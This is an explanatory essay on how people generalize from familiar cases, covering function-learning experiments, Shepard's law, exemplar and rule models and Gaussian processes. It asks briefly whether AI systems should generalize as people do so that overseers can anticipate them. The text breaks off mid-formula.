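# How people generalize from familiar cases to new ones, and whether AI systems should do the same

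## What it means to generalize beyond experience

Generalization is applying what was learned from some cases to new ones. Nearly all judgment involves it, because situations hardly ever repeat exactly. The psychologist Roger Shepard concluded in 1987 that psychology's first general law ought to be a law of generalization. *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"* (Schulz, 2018) takes his argument as its starting point. People generalize about quantities, words and moral rules.

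The first example is a trend line. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It extended that trend to predict that within five years AI would handle many software tasks that take people a month. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. On that curve, the growth rate had already peaked, on 6 June 2025.

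The second case concerns the word "sandwich". A property developer in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had agreed to allow no restaurant on his land except one selling "made-to-order" or "subway-style" sandwiches, and the agreement named Subway and Jimmy John's as examples. He then wanted to lease to a taco restaurant. The Library of Congress's *As a Matter of Law, Is a Taco a Sandwich?* (2024) recounts that in May 2024 a judge held that tacos and burritos are Mexican-style sandwiches, and added that Greek gyros, Indian naan wraps and Vietnamese banh mi would also qualify. Nobody who wrote the agreement seems to have had any of these foods in mind.

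The third is the moral rule against cutting in line. Most people accept it but can think of someone they would let through. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected judgments from 301 people on 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. For example, one customer is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes while another's leaves in three hours. Approval varied by degrees from case to case, whereas it would have been close to zero everywhere if people had simply applied the rule. Adding a single exception, that you may cut if you don't want the main thing the queue is for, didn't account for the pattern either.

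### Why the data never settle the answer

Suppose someone makes three observations. An input of 1 gives an output of 2, an input of 2 gives 4, and an input of 3 gives 6. The obvious guess is that the output is twice the input. But the formula

$$y = 2x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

passes through all three points whatever the value of $c$, because the last term is zero at each of them. So does $2x + 3\sin(\pi x)$, since the sine is zero at every whole number. All of these functions fit the observations perfectly, and they disagree elsewhere:

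| Function | At 1, 2, 3 | At 2.5 | At 4 | At 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| $2x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ | 2, 4, 6 | 4.625 | 14 | 72 |
| $2x - (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ | 2, 4, 6 | 5.375 | 2 | −48 |
| $2x + 3\sin(\pi x)$ | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

More data would eliminate some of these candidates, but infinitely many would remain. For any finite set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, adding $c\,(x-x_1)\cdots(x-x_n)$ to a function that fits the data gives another that fits equally well, for any nonzero constant $c$. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data are compatible with many hypotheses that disagree about unseen cases. Measurement error allows still more hypotheses, because they no longer have to pass exactly through the points.

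A learner who answers "8" for an input of 4 is therefore relying on something besides the three observations. This is usually called an inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one way of generalizing to another. "Bias" is not a criticism here. An inductive bias may be a preference for simple formulas, knowledge from other problems, or an inborn limit on which hypotheses the learner considers. A learner without one would have no reason to prefer 8 to 14 or to −1,000.

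The Indiana judge had the same difficulty. Subway and Jimmy John's are examples of "shops that put fillings between pieces of bread", "shops that wrap fillings in something made of dough" and "American sandwich chains", but only the second category includes taco shops. *Unifying principles of generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) describes a milder version, in which someone who has learned the word "sandwich" from paninis and subs immediately accepts a grilled cheese as a sandwich but hesitates over a hot dog.

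Extrapolating the METR trend can give very different forecasts depending on the curve chosen. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results: a steady exponential, two more flexible curves that turned out to accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential curve gave an average date of July 2032 for AI reaching tasks that take a person 125 years. The accelerating curves gave December 2029 and June 2030, while the levelling curve almost never reached that point. The post concludes that the choice between the curves depends mainly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

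Ge and colleagues also concede that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. Their curve had a smaller average squared error than METR's, though they caution that the two fits minimized different quantities. Some inductive bias was therefore unavoidable, and they reasonably turned to a theory that recent gains came from a single innovation, training models to reason step by step, whose benefits would run out unless another breakthrough followed. But the flattening they predicted did not come. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the next model to appear departed from their curve. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

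### Inside and outside the range

Interpolation is judging a new case that lies between cases already seen, while extrapolation is judging one that lies outside their range. In the table, judging 2.5 is interpolation, and judging 4 or 6 is extrapolation.

Look at the first three functions. At 2.5 they differ by less than one unit, at 4 by 12, and at 6 by 120. Nearby observations on both sides hold a smooth function in place, and beyond the last observation nothing does. (The sine function is the exception that shows what "smooth" is contributing. It is far off at 2.5 and then agrees exactly with the straight line at 4 and 6. A learner who ignores it has already used an inductive bias, just one that nearly everybody shares.)

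This is why psychologists who want to know what a learner already believes look at extrapolation. Two people who give the same answer at 2.5 may still hold quite different views of the function, and their answers at 6 are much more likely to reveal the difference. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, note that quite different models of the learner can also produce similar errors in interpolation, whereas prior beliefs have more influence on extrapolation. A Purdue University doctoral thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found this influence strong enough that subjects tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training function very well.

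### Priors and Bayes' rule

One can put an inductive bias into numbers by writing it as a prior, the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then gives the probabilities the learner should have afterwards. In words: multiply the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of getting these data if that hypothesis were true, do the same for every rival, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$,

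$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(d \mid h)$ is the likelihood, and $P(h \mid d)$ is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The sum runs over all the hypotheses the learner considers.

Suppose the same three observations now include a little measurement error, and the learner considers only two hypotheses. Under the "straight" hypothesis, the output is always twice the input, while under the "levelling" hypothesis, it is twice the input up to 3 and stays at 6 for larger inputs. The learner thinks straight lines are common, so it assigns a prior of 0.8 to "straight" and 0.2 to "levelling". Both hypotheses imply the same outputs at inputs 1, 2 and 3, so the likelihoods are equal and the posteriors remain 0.8 and 0.2. The observations therefore provide no evidence about which hypothesis is right.

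A fourth observation then shows that an input of 5 gives an output of 7, where the straight hypothesis implies 10 and the levelling one implies 6. Suppose that, given the measurement error, a reading of 7 has probability 0.05 if the function is straight and 0.40 if it levels off. Multiplying by the learner's earlier probabilities for the two hypotheses gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. For an input of 6, where the hypotheses imply 12 and 6, the learner's average prediction drops from 10.8 to 8.

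A second learner with priors of 0.5 and 0.5 would have predicted 9 before the fourth observation and about 6.7 after it. Both learners reason correctly from the same data but disagree because their priors differ. More observations beyond 3 would make their predictions converge, but no number of observations between 1 and 3 would.

Bayes' rule describes what an ideal learner would conclude from a given prior. Psychologists who use it don't assume that people do this arithmetic in their heads. They can also work backwards from people's answers to find the prior that would make those answers sensible. Critics object that researchers can make a great deal of behaviour look rational if they are free to choose any prior. The objection is fair, but researchers can address it by checking the inferred prior against answers they didn't use to infer it, or against how often things of that kind occur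 in the world.

### The standard function learning experiment

Function learning is learning from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a rental car driver, who has to find out how hard to press the pedal for a given acceleration. In the laboratory, researchers train people on inputs from part of a scale, telling them the right answer each time, and then test them without feedback on new inputs inside and outside that part.

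DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, ran a version that later researchers keep returning to. They told 108 students that an unknown substance causes arousal and asked them to learn how much arousal each amount causes. On each trial, a bar on the screen showed an amount on a scale from 0 to 100. The student predicted the arousal by filling in a second bar, which ran from 0 to 250, and then a third bar showed the correct level. The students completed 200 of these trials, all with amounts between 30 and 70. Depending on the group, the hidden function was a straight line, an exponential curve that rose and flattened, or a quadratic that rose to a peak at 50 and fell again. The students then completed 45 trials without feedback, with 15 new amounts within the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

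By the end of training, the students' average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale. On new amounts within the trained range it was 3.2, so they interpolated nearly as well as they remembered. Outside that range, their answers on average went well beyond any response they had learned, and in roughly the right direction, but were systematically too low for the straight line and too high for the two curves. A second experiment used only the quadratic, with a story about a plant hormone and plant height. Students were told only to learn the individual pairs, with no mention of a relationship, yet their extrapolation was almost the same as in the first experiment.

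Individual learners differed in ways that the group averages did not show. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five did so only at the low end, and two did not extrapolate and instead kept giving responses from training. Even the 29 did not simply continue the curve they had been trained on. The true function falls almost to zero toward the ends of the scale, but their answers there averaged about 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. DeLosh and colleagues note that training and interpolation performance alone would not have revealed these differences between learners.

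Other experiments use the same logic but present the data differently. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses one in which people looked at 24 scatter plots and drew the function they thought lay behind each. Sometimes the points filled the plot, and sometimes they took up only the middle 40 percent, so people had to extend the line beyond them. With scatter plots, people don't have to remember the points, which helps if the aim is to study expectations rather than learning speed. Psychologists long disagreed about whether people generalize by comparing new cases with remembered examples or by applying explicit rules. Many now prefer models such as Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions), which, as Wu and colleagues explain, can be described either way.

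### Overseers

An overseer is a person responsible for checking an AI system, correcting it or deciding where to use it. Overseers have to generalize too, because they see the system act in only some cases and must guess from those how it will act in the rest.

New cases can differ greatly from familiar ones. METR (2026) points out that its test tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a human, so METR says there is no right answer to whether a system with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, given the same feedback from a manager. An overseer deciding whether to hand over such a project is extrapolating from one kind of task to another, rather than from shorter tasks to longer ones of the same kind.

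The AI system also generalizes. Awad and colleagues observe that a system built on explicit rules will go wrong where a rule is too general for an unusual case, and that one trained on examples will go wrong where a justified exception looks nothing like its training data. Either kind of system could misjudge the diabetic in the deli queue. The system may also generalize differently from its overseer. Suppose a system learned from the three observations above and its predictions level off beyond 3, while its overseer, like most people, expects a straight line. Every test between 1 and 3 will come out as the overseer expects, so the mismatch will appear only when somebody uses the system at a value beyond 3, such as 5.

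Some researchers conclude that AI systems should generalize the way people do, so that the people in charge can anticipate what the systems will do. Others doubt that this would help, or that the human way is good enough to copy. Whether AI systems should generalize as people do depends on how people generalize, because the proposal is specific only if people have a way of generalizing that someone can describe.

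## Similarity or explicit rules: the two older accounts

The two older accounts of generalization differ over whether people compare new cases with remembered ones (the similarity account) or apply explicit rules (the rule account). For example, someone might call a taco a sandwich because it reminds her of a wrap (similarity) or because she considers any filling held in dough to be a sandwich (a rule).

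Neither account has come through the experiments on extrapolation undamaged.

### Shepard's law

In 1987, Shepard published a quantitative law for the similarity account. The law holds that the probability of generalizing from one item to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in "psychological space", a map on which items that people find alike lie close together.

To draw such a map, a researcher teaches people a different response to each of a small set of items, such as colours, and counts how often they give one item's response to another. A procedure called multidimensional scaling uses the rank order of these confusions to place the pairs people confuse most often closest together. The researcher then plots the confusions against the distances on the map. Because the procedure uses only the rank order, it ensures that the curve falls but does not determine its shape.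 Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The generalized universal law of generalization*, list results that fit an exponential curve, including confusions between speech sounds and between circles of different sizes, colour judgments by people and pigeons, and honeybees' generalization from one place to another.

Shepard also had an explanation for the shape. Suppose a bird eats a berry and finds it good. Other good berries occupy some region of the bird's psychological space, which Shepard and Kannappan call a "consequential" region. The bird knows that this region contains the berry it ate, but knows nothing else about the region's location, size or shape.

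The one-dimensional case is simple enough to work out in full. Let the region be an interval of length $s$ that contains the known item $x$. The interval could sit anywhere that still covers $x$, so its left end is equally likely to be at any point from $x-s$ to $x$. A second item, at distance $d$ to the right of $x$, falls inside only if that left end is within $s-d$ of $x$. The probability that the two items share the region is therefore

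$$\frac{s-d}{s} = 1 - \frac{d}{s},$$

or zero if $d$ is greater than $s$. For a region of known size, then, generalization would fall in a straight line and stop at $d = s$.

The bird doesn't know the size, so it has to average over the possibilities. Take the prior

$$p(s) = \frac{s}{m^2}\,e^{-s/m},$$

under which the most probable length is $m$ and the average length is $2m$. (One gets this prior by supposing that lengths in the world follow an exponential distribution and that a longer region is proportionately more likely to be one that contains $x$.) Only regions longer than $d$ contribute, so the probability of generalizing is

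$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty \left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)\frac{s}{m^2}\,e^{-s/m}\,ds = \frac{1}{m^2}\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,e^{-s/m}\,ds.$$

Writing $u$ for $s-d$ turns this into

$$g(d) = \frac{e^{-d/m}}{m^2}\int_0^\infty u\,e^{-u/m}\,du = e^{-d/m},$$

because the last integral equals $m^2$. With $m = 1$, the probability is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ at a distance of 1 and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ at a distance of 2. Each further unit multiplies it by the same 0.37. If the bird had known that the region was exactly 2 units long, the probabilities would have been 0.5 and 0.

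Whether the curve is exactly exponential depends on the prior. With $p(s) = e^{-s}$ instead, the same calculation gives about 0.15 and 0.04, a curve that drops faster at first but also flattens out. Shepard tried a range of assumptions and usually got a curve close to exponential. His argument is appealing because the curve comes from uncertainty about how far a property extends, so it should appear in any creature that has to guess this, whatever its nervous system is like.

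Chater and Vitányi point to exceptions in many data sets, where confusions follow a Gaussian curve, $e^{-d^2}$, which stays nearly flat at short distances before dropping steeply. Shepard answered that people in those experiments had trouble telling the items apart, and that perceptual errors tend to be Gaussian. This is plausible, but it restricts the law to cases where people can tell the items apart and are unsure only whether to treat them alike.

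### A test on photographs

Most of the older evidence came from small sets of simple items, because the number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of items. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They already had 214,200 ratings of how similar the things in two pictures were. They then collected 390,819 generalization ratings by asking 2,406 people in the United States how likely the animal in the right picture was to have enzyme X132 if the animal in the left picture had it. The enzyme is fictitious, so nobody could know the answer from biology.

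The researchers placed the pictures on four-dimensional maps and fitted four kinds of curve to the ratings. The table shows what share of the variation in the ratings each curve accounts for.

| Ratings | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic | Very flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.854 | 0.858 |
| Similarity, fruits | 0.575 | 0.441 | 0.563 | 0.581 |
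| Similarity, vegetables | 0.645 | 0.509 | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Enzyme, animals | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.523 |
| Enzyme, fruits | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| Enzyme, vegetables | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.209 |

The exponential beats the straight line in every row, and the very flexible curve hardly improves on it. But the quadratic comes close to a tie, and on the enzyme question even the straight line is only about two points behind. I.e. the data strongly favour a curve that drops steeply and then flattens, and only weakly favour the exponential in particular. (The low figures for vegetables are mostly noise. Two random halves of the enzyme ratings correlated at only 0.19 with each other, so no curve could have fitted them tightly.)

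### Goodman's objection

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea of similarity. As Wu and colleagues summarize his criticism, any two things are alike in endless ways, and the choice of which ways count is arbitrary. A taco is like a sub because both are filled lunches, and like a birthday card because both are folded. If a theorist can choose the relevant features after seeing what people do, no behavior could contradict the claim that people generalize to similar things.

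The claim is not empty when similarity is measured from confusions, because the researcher doesn't pick the features and the curve could have been a straight line, or a plateau followed by a sharp drop. But a similarity map based on one kind of judgment may predict another kind poorly. In the photograph study, people's similarity ratings and their enzyme ratings for the same pairs correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Marjieh and colleagues leave open which features people rely on when they generalize and how the weights differ when they judge similarity. So a weaker form of Goodman's point still holds. Similarity can be measured, but predicting a new kind of generalization still requires knowing which similarity matters for it.

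It also isn't obvious how to put complex items such as birds, speeches or court cases on a map, because each is a set of parts in a certain arrangement. Chater and Vitányi propose a single distance for everything, the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one item into a description of the other. A photograph and its negative differ at nearly every point, but they are almost identical on this measure because "swap black and white" is a very short program. Chater and Vitányi prove that a version of Shepard's law holds for this distance. No computer can calculate it in general, though, and they offer the result as an idealization, not as a description of what brains do.

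### From exemplars to the ALM model

Shepard's law covers generalization from one remembered item, and models of categorization extend it to many. For each category, an exemplar model stores every example and adds up a new item's similarity to them, while a prototype model stores only an average and compares the new item with that.

Prototype and exemplar models can disagree. Suppose the members of category A have sizes 1 and 9, the members of category B have sizes 3 and 6, and a new item has size 5. The average size is 5 in A and 4.5 in B, so a prototype model favours A. An exemplar model that measures similarity as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the difference in size, gives A a total similarity of $2e^{-4} \approx 0.04$ and B a total of $e^{-2} + e^{-1} \approx 0.50$. If it assigns the item to each category with probability proportional to these totals, it will assign it to B about 93 percent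 of the time. DeLosh and colleagues judged in the 1990s that the evidence on category learning, on balance, favoured exemplar models.

That success made it natural to try the same idea on functions. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues turned a leading exemplar model of categorization into the associative learning model, or ALM, in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*. In the version that DeLosh and colleagues tested, ALM has one unit for each possible input (0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 100) and output (0 to 250). Each training trial has four steps.

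1. An input $x$ activates the unit for that input and, more weakly, the units near it. The unit for the value $x_i$ gets activation $a_i = e^{-\gamma(x-x_i)^2}$, where a small $\gamma$ means that activation spreads widely.
2. Activation passes to the output units through weighted connections, so that output unit $j$ receives $o_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i$.
3. The model chooses a response with probability proportional to these activations. Its average answer is $\sum_j y_j o_j / \sum_j o_j$, where $y_j$ is the output that unit $j$ stands for.
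4. The correct answer $z$ activates the output units near it, with strengths $f_j(z)$. Each connection then changes by $\alpha\,[f_j(z) - o_j]\,a_i$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, so that connections from active inputs move toward the right answer.

Suppose the model is given an input of 40 and then the correct answer, 118. Connections from units around 40 to units around 118 get stronger, so when 41 first comes up, the model already tends toward answers near 118. It interpolates well without learning a rule for the whole function. It also accounts for how quickly people learn different kinds of function. For example, people learn a smooth relationship faster than random pairings of the same values. The model does too, because what it learns about one input also changes its answers for neighbouring inputs, which helps only if the correct answers are similar.

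### Learning a rule

The rule account of function learning begins with Carroll (1963), in *Functional Learning*. He assumed that each learner has a general form of function available and learns by setting its parameters. In the version he worked with, the form is a weighted sum of simpler functions, for instance

$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 x^2 + \dots$$

Once the learner has settled on the weights, the formula gives an answer for any input, even one far from the familiar examples. Carroll's subjects saw lines of different lengths and responded with lines of their own. They learned linear and quadratic relationships better than random pairings and, according to a 2015 review by Lucas and colleagues, extrapolated appropriately. A learner who could only repeat the response to the nearest example wouldn't have extrapolated.

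In the 1970s the psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed that people try a straight line first, then a quadratic, then a cubic. This fits the order in which people find functions difficult. Busemeyer and colleagues review the experiments on this, including Brehmer's, and rank functions from easiest to hardest: rising straight lines, other functions that always rise, functions that always fall, functions that change direction, and cycles. They also report that people learning an S-shaped function begin with answers that look most like a straight line and only gradually move toward the S.

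If people test hypotheses, they should sometimes switch suddenly from one to another. The Purdue thesis *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* looked for such switches and found abrupt changes from trial to trial. More recently, Seow reported preliminary evidence of similar jumps. ALM changes its connections a little at a time, so there is no obvious reason to expect such jumps from it.

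The order of difficulty is weaker evidence for the rule account than it seems, because ALM produces much the same order. Lucas and colleagues (2015) compare the errors of people and models on 13 learning tasks. ALM's errors correlated with people's at 0.83, compared with only 0.45 for a network that learns weights for polynomial rules, although both models' correlations averaged above 0.95 within single experiments.

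Category learning provides better evidence for rules. In experiments that Michael Erickson and John Kruschke published in 1998, people learned to sort rectangles by one simple rule, with a few exceptions that had their own labels. They then saw rectangles outside the trained range. Some of these were closer to an exception than to any rectangle that followed the rule. An exemplar model predicts that people will give these the exception's label, but people mostly applied the rule. Other researchers later modified an exemplar model to account for this result. In 2008, Stephen Denton, Kruschke and Erickson reported a new experiment whose results the modified model couldn't fit. A hybrid model with separate parts for rules and exemplars did better.

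### Testing both accounts outside the training range

DeLosh and colleagues designed their 1997 experiment to distinguish between the accounts. Each student trained on 8, 20 or 50 distinct inputs, all between 30 and 70. The researchers thought a short list might encourage students to memorize and a long one might encourage them to look for a rule, but the number of inputs made no reliable difference to learning or extrapolation.

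They adjusted each model to match the last 50 training trials, then used it without further adjustment to predict the answers for the untrained inputs. This is a demanding test because the model can't be tuned to those answers.

ALM failed this test. For the linear function, $y = 2.2x + 30$, the correct answers in training ran from 96 to 184, while the correct answer for an input of 90 is 228. ALM has connections only to answers at or near those in its training, so its response to 90 can't get far above 184. DeLosh and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.003 to 3.0, which covers both very wide and very narrow spreads of activation, and none produced substantial extrapolation. Nearly all the students went well beyond the answers they had learned.

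The first rule model, which used polynomials, had the opposite problem of being more accurate than the students. It learned the linear and quadratic functions and continued them perfectly, while the students, as the previous section described, came out too low on the straight line and too high on the two curves. A second rule model, which works with logarithms, did make errors, but some were in the opposite direction from the students'. At the upper end of the straight line, for instance, it was too high. The researchers tried polynomials up to the tenth power in both models, and none reproduced the students' pattern.

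The straight line is the hardest case for the rule account to explain. No rule is simpler, and the students were very accurate inside the trained range, but their answers still fell below the line at both ends. One can defend the account by arguing, as Said and Fischer do in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, that a person who extrapolates inaccurately may still have learned the rule. That seems right, but errors in applying the rule would have to go consistently in one direction to explain these data, and the rule models of the time included nothing that would produce this pattern.

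DeLosh and colleagues proposed a repair, which they called the extrapolation-association model, or EXAM. It learns in the same way as ALM but constructs its answers differently. Given a new input $x$, it finds a similar trained input $x_i$, recalls the answer that goes with it, recalls the answers for the trained inputs on either side, and draws a straight line:

$$\hat{y} = m(x_i) + \frac{m(x_{i+1}) - m(x_{i-1})}{x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}}\,(x - x_i)$$

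Here $m$ is the answer that the associative part of the model has learned. At the edge of the trained range, $x_i$ replaces the missing neighbour.

For example, consider the quadratic $y = 210 - (x-50)^2/12$ and a student from the group with eight training inputs. The two highest inputs were 64 and 69.5, with correct answers of about 193.7 and 178.3. If the student has learned these perfectly, the slope between them is about −2.8. For an input of 90, EXAM starts at 178.3 and follows that slope for another 20.5 units, which gives about 121. The true value is 77. EXAM's answer is too high because it follows a straight line while the curve keeps getting steeper. The students' answers were also too high.

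The sag on the linear function needs another explanation, because a straight line through perfectly learned points is the function itself. EXAM can produce the sag if training ends before learning is complete. The outermost inputs have neighbours on only one side, so they benefit less from feedback on nearby inputs and are learned more slowly than inputs in the middle of the range. Since the model's answers rise from zero during training, the outermost answers are still slightly low when it ends, and the line drawn through them is tilted.

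Lucas and colleagues (2015) report that EXAM's predictions outside the trained range correlated with the students' average answers at 0.999 for the linear function, 0.997 for the exponential and 0.961 for the quadratic. They also note that these figures rely on two parameters chosen separately for each function. When DeLosh and colleagues used the same values for all three, EXAM still erred in the same direction as the students on the curves, but its predictions for the linear function formed a perfectly straight line, without the sag. The model's explanation of the sag, the most awkward result, is therefore unsatisfying, because it depends on the students in the linear group having learned somewhat differently from the others.

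EXAM extrapolates with a rule, "continue in a straight line", which DeLosh and colleagues added because similarity alone could not extrapolate. They were open about this and presented EXAM as a synthesis of similarity and rules.

### When people don't extrapolate in a straight line

People can extrapolate a bend as well as continue along the last slope they saw. In 2004 Lewis Bott and Evan Heit published experiments with periodic functions, which rise and fall repeatedly. People find these functions hard to learn and extend, but Lucas and colleagues (2015) cite the experiments as evidence that people can extrapolate nonlinearly, which EXAM doesn't account for. EXAM extrapolates along a single slope from the edge of the known examples, so its predictions can't change direction at the next peak.

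Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, went further and set a task in which linear extrapolation gives no definite answer. People saw two horizontal bars and predicted the length of a third, with all lengths on a scale from 0 to 1. They practised on 40 pairs of bar lengths that fall on a single straight line when the first length is plotted against the second. The test used 36 pairs spread evenly over the whole square of possible pairs.

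In a simplified example, the two lengths in every practice pair add up to 1, and the answer is always the length of the longer bar. The rule "take the longer bar" fits. So does a rule that ignores the second bar and says "one half, plus the distance of the first bar's length from one half". For a new pair in which both bars are 0.2 long, the first rule gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.8. The practice pairs contain no information about what happens off the line where the lengths add up to 1. There is no slope to continue, because infinitely many flat surfaces pass through the same line.

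As a control, the researchers also made a rotated version of each task that replaces one bar length with its complement, for example $y$ with $1-y$. Rotation leaves the distances between practice pairs unchanged, so models based on distance or linear extrapolation generally predict no difference between the two versions. The table shows the average error on the test pairs for the 32 people whose data they analysed.

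| Original function | Error | Rotated function | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.039 | $1-y$ | 0.055 |
| Larger of $x$ and $y$ | 0.046 | Larger of $x$ and $1-y$ | 0.130 |
| Average of $x$ and $y$ | 0.071 | Average of $x$ and $1-y$ | 0.151 |
| $xy$ | 0.092 | $x(1-y)$ | 0.140 |
| Difference between $x$ and $y$ | 0.123 | Difference between $x$ and $1-y$ | 0.247 |

People did well on the original functions, three of which are nonlinear. For each function, most people's answers matched the true function better than any alternative the researchers checked. All the rotated versions except the first were reliably harder. Many people could also describe the original functions in words, such as "the larger of the two values", but they more often expressed confusion about the rotated ones.

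This is about as direct as evidence for explicit rules gets. But adults already know how to take averages, products, differences and maxima, so the experiment shows people choosing a familiar rule rather than inventing a new one.

The preference for straight lines may depend partly on memory. People expect lines in most function learning experiments, where they see one example at a time and have to remember the others. When they see all the points at once in a scatter plot, they can discover and extend complicated curves. *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* compares the two kinds of task directly and attributes the differences to how much of the data people have available. If so, people may fall back on EXAM's linear step when they can recall only a couple of examples near the edge, and the step would be weaker evidence of what they believe functions are usually like.

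### What is left unexplained

EXAM still does well where its assumptions hold, and the rule account has gaps that nonlinear extrapolation doesn't fill. Busemeyer and colleagues complain that Brehmer never specified how people reject a hypothesis or choose the parameters for testing one. McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005), in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, were the first to give the rule models psychologically based learning mechanisms, more than forty years after Carroll. But a theorist still has to decide which rules to include. Carroll's polynomials don't include "the larger of the two", and a theorist who adds it after seeing the results is open to a version of Goodman's complaint. The rule account also explains little about what people do when no rule they know fits. People still answer in such cases, and Wu and colleagues note that with enough practice they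 can learn to interpolate almost any function.

Some people may generalize by similarity and others by rules. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, found that some people in a function learning task extrapolated as though they had stored the examples, and others as though they had worked out the rule. They describe these as stable tendencies, and a person's tendency was associated with working memory capacity, which is how much someone can hold in mind while doing something else. A group average might therefore mix the two kinds of learner and describe neither accurately.

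The older forms of both accounts fail to explain some results. In a 2004 experiment by Michael Kalish and colleagues, the training points formed two parallel line segments at different heights with a gap between them. For inputs in the gap, many people gave some answers that continued the lower line and others that continued the upper one. A polynomial rule and EXAM each give one best answer for each input. Kalish and colleagues built a model that allows two answers by assuming that people store several straight lines and choose among them, but later work found that its extrapolations differ from people's.

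Both accounts also leave out what people knew before the experiment began. The Purdue thesis found that people fall back on this knowledge when they extrapolate, and none of the major models of the time adequately explained this. ALM and EXAM start with blank connections, and the polynomial models start with, at most, a preference for simple formulas. Explaining the finding would require an explicit prior over whole functions. Gaussian processes provide one, and it can be read as either rules or similarity.

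## Gaussian processes: an account that joins rules and similarity

In *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (2008), Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues argued that the rule account and the similarity account describe the same learner. They started from the problem the learner faces rather than the mental mechanism. The learner has a few noisy observations and some expectations about what functions are usually like, and must make the best prediction for a new input. Statisticians call this problem regression. One of their methods averages over explicit formulas and another compares inputs, and the two give identical answers when their assumptions match. In 2015 Lucas and colleagues published a fuller version of the account and tested it on more experiments.

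### A prior over whole functions

There are far too many functions to list with a probability beside each. A Gaussian process instead specifies only how the outputs at any finite set of inputs are likely to vary together. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the usual textbook, defines a Gaussian process in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of the unknown function, one for each input. For example, before the learner sees any data, its beliefs about $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$ form a three-dimensional bell curve.

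A joint Gaussian needs a mean for each variable and a covariance for each pair. So a Gaussian process needs a mean function $m$ and a kernel $k$:

$$m(x) = E[f(x)], \qquad k(x,x') = E\big[(f(x)-m(x))(f(x')-m(x'))\big]$$

The mean function is what the learner would guess with no data, and people who use these models often set it to zero. The kernel says how strongly the outputs at two inputs go together. A common choice is

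$$k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2},$$

which gives a covariance of 1 between an output and itself, 0.61 between outputs whose inputs are one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. Functions drawn at random from this prior are smooth curves that wander up and down, and it takes about one unit of input for them to change much. Dividing the distance by a "length-scale" $\ell$ before squaring it stretches the curves out.

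### From the prior to a prediction

With one observation the calculation is short. If the learner has seen output $y_1$ at input $x_1$, with measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average prediction at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\frac{k(x_*,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\;y_1.$$

Suppose the learner uses the smooth kernel above and sees an output of 1 at input 1, with noise variance 0.01. It then predicts 0.61/1.01, or about 0.60, at input 2. The prediction is about 60 percent of the observed output because the two inputs are fairly similar.

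With $n$ observations, put the outputs in a vector $\mathbf{y}$, the kernel values between every pair of observed inputs in a matrix $K$, and the kernel values between the new input and each observed one in a vector $\mathbf{k}_*$. The prediction is a Gaussian with mean and variance

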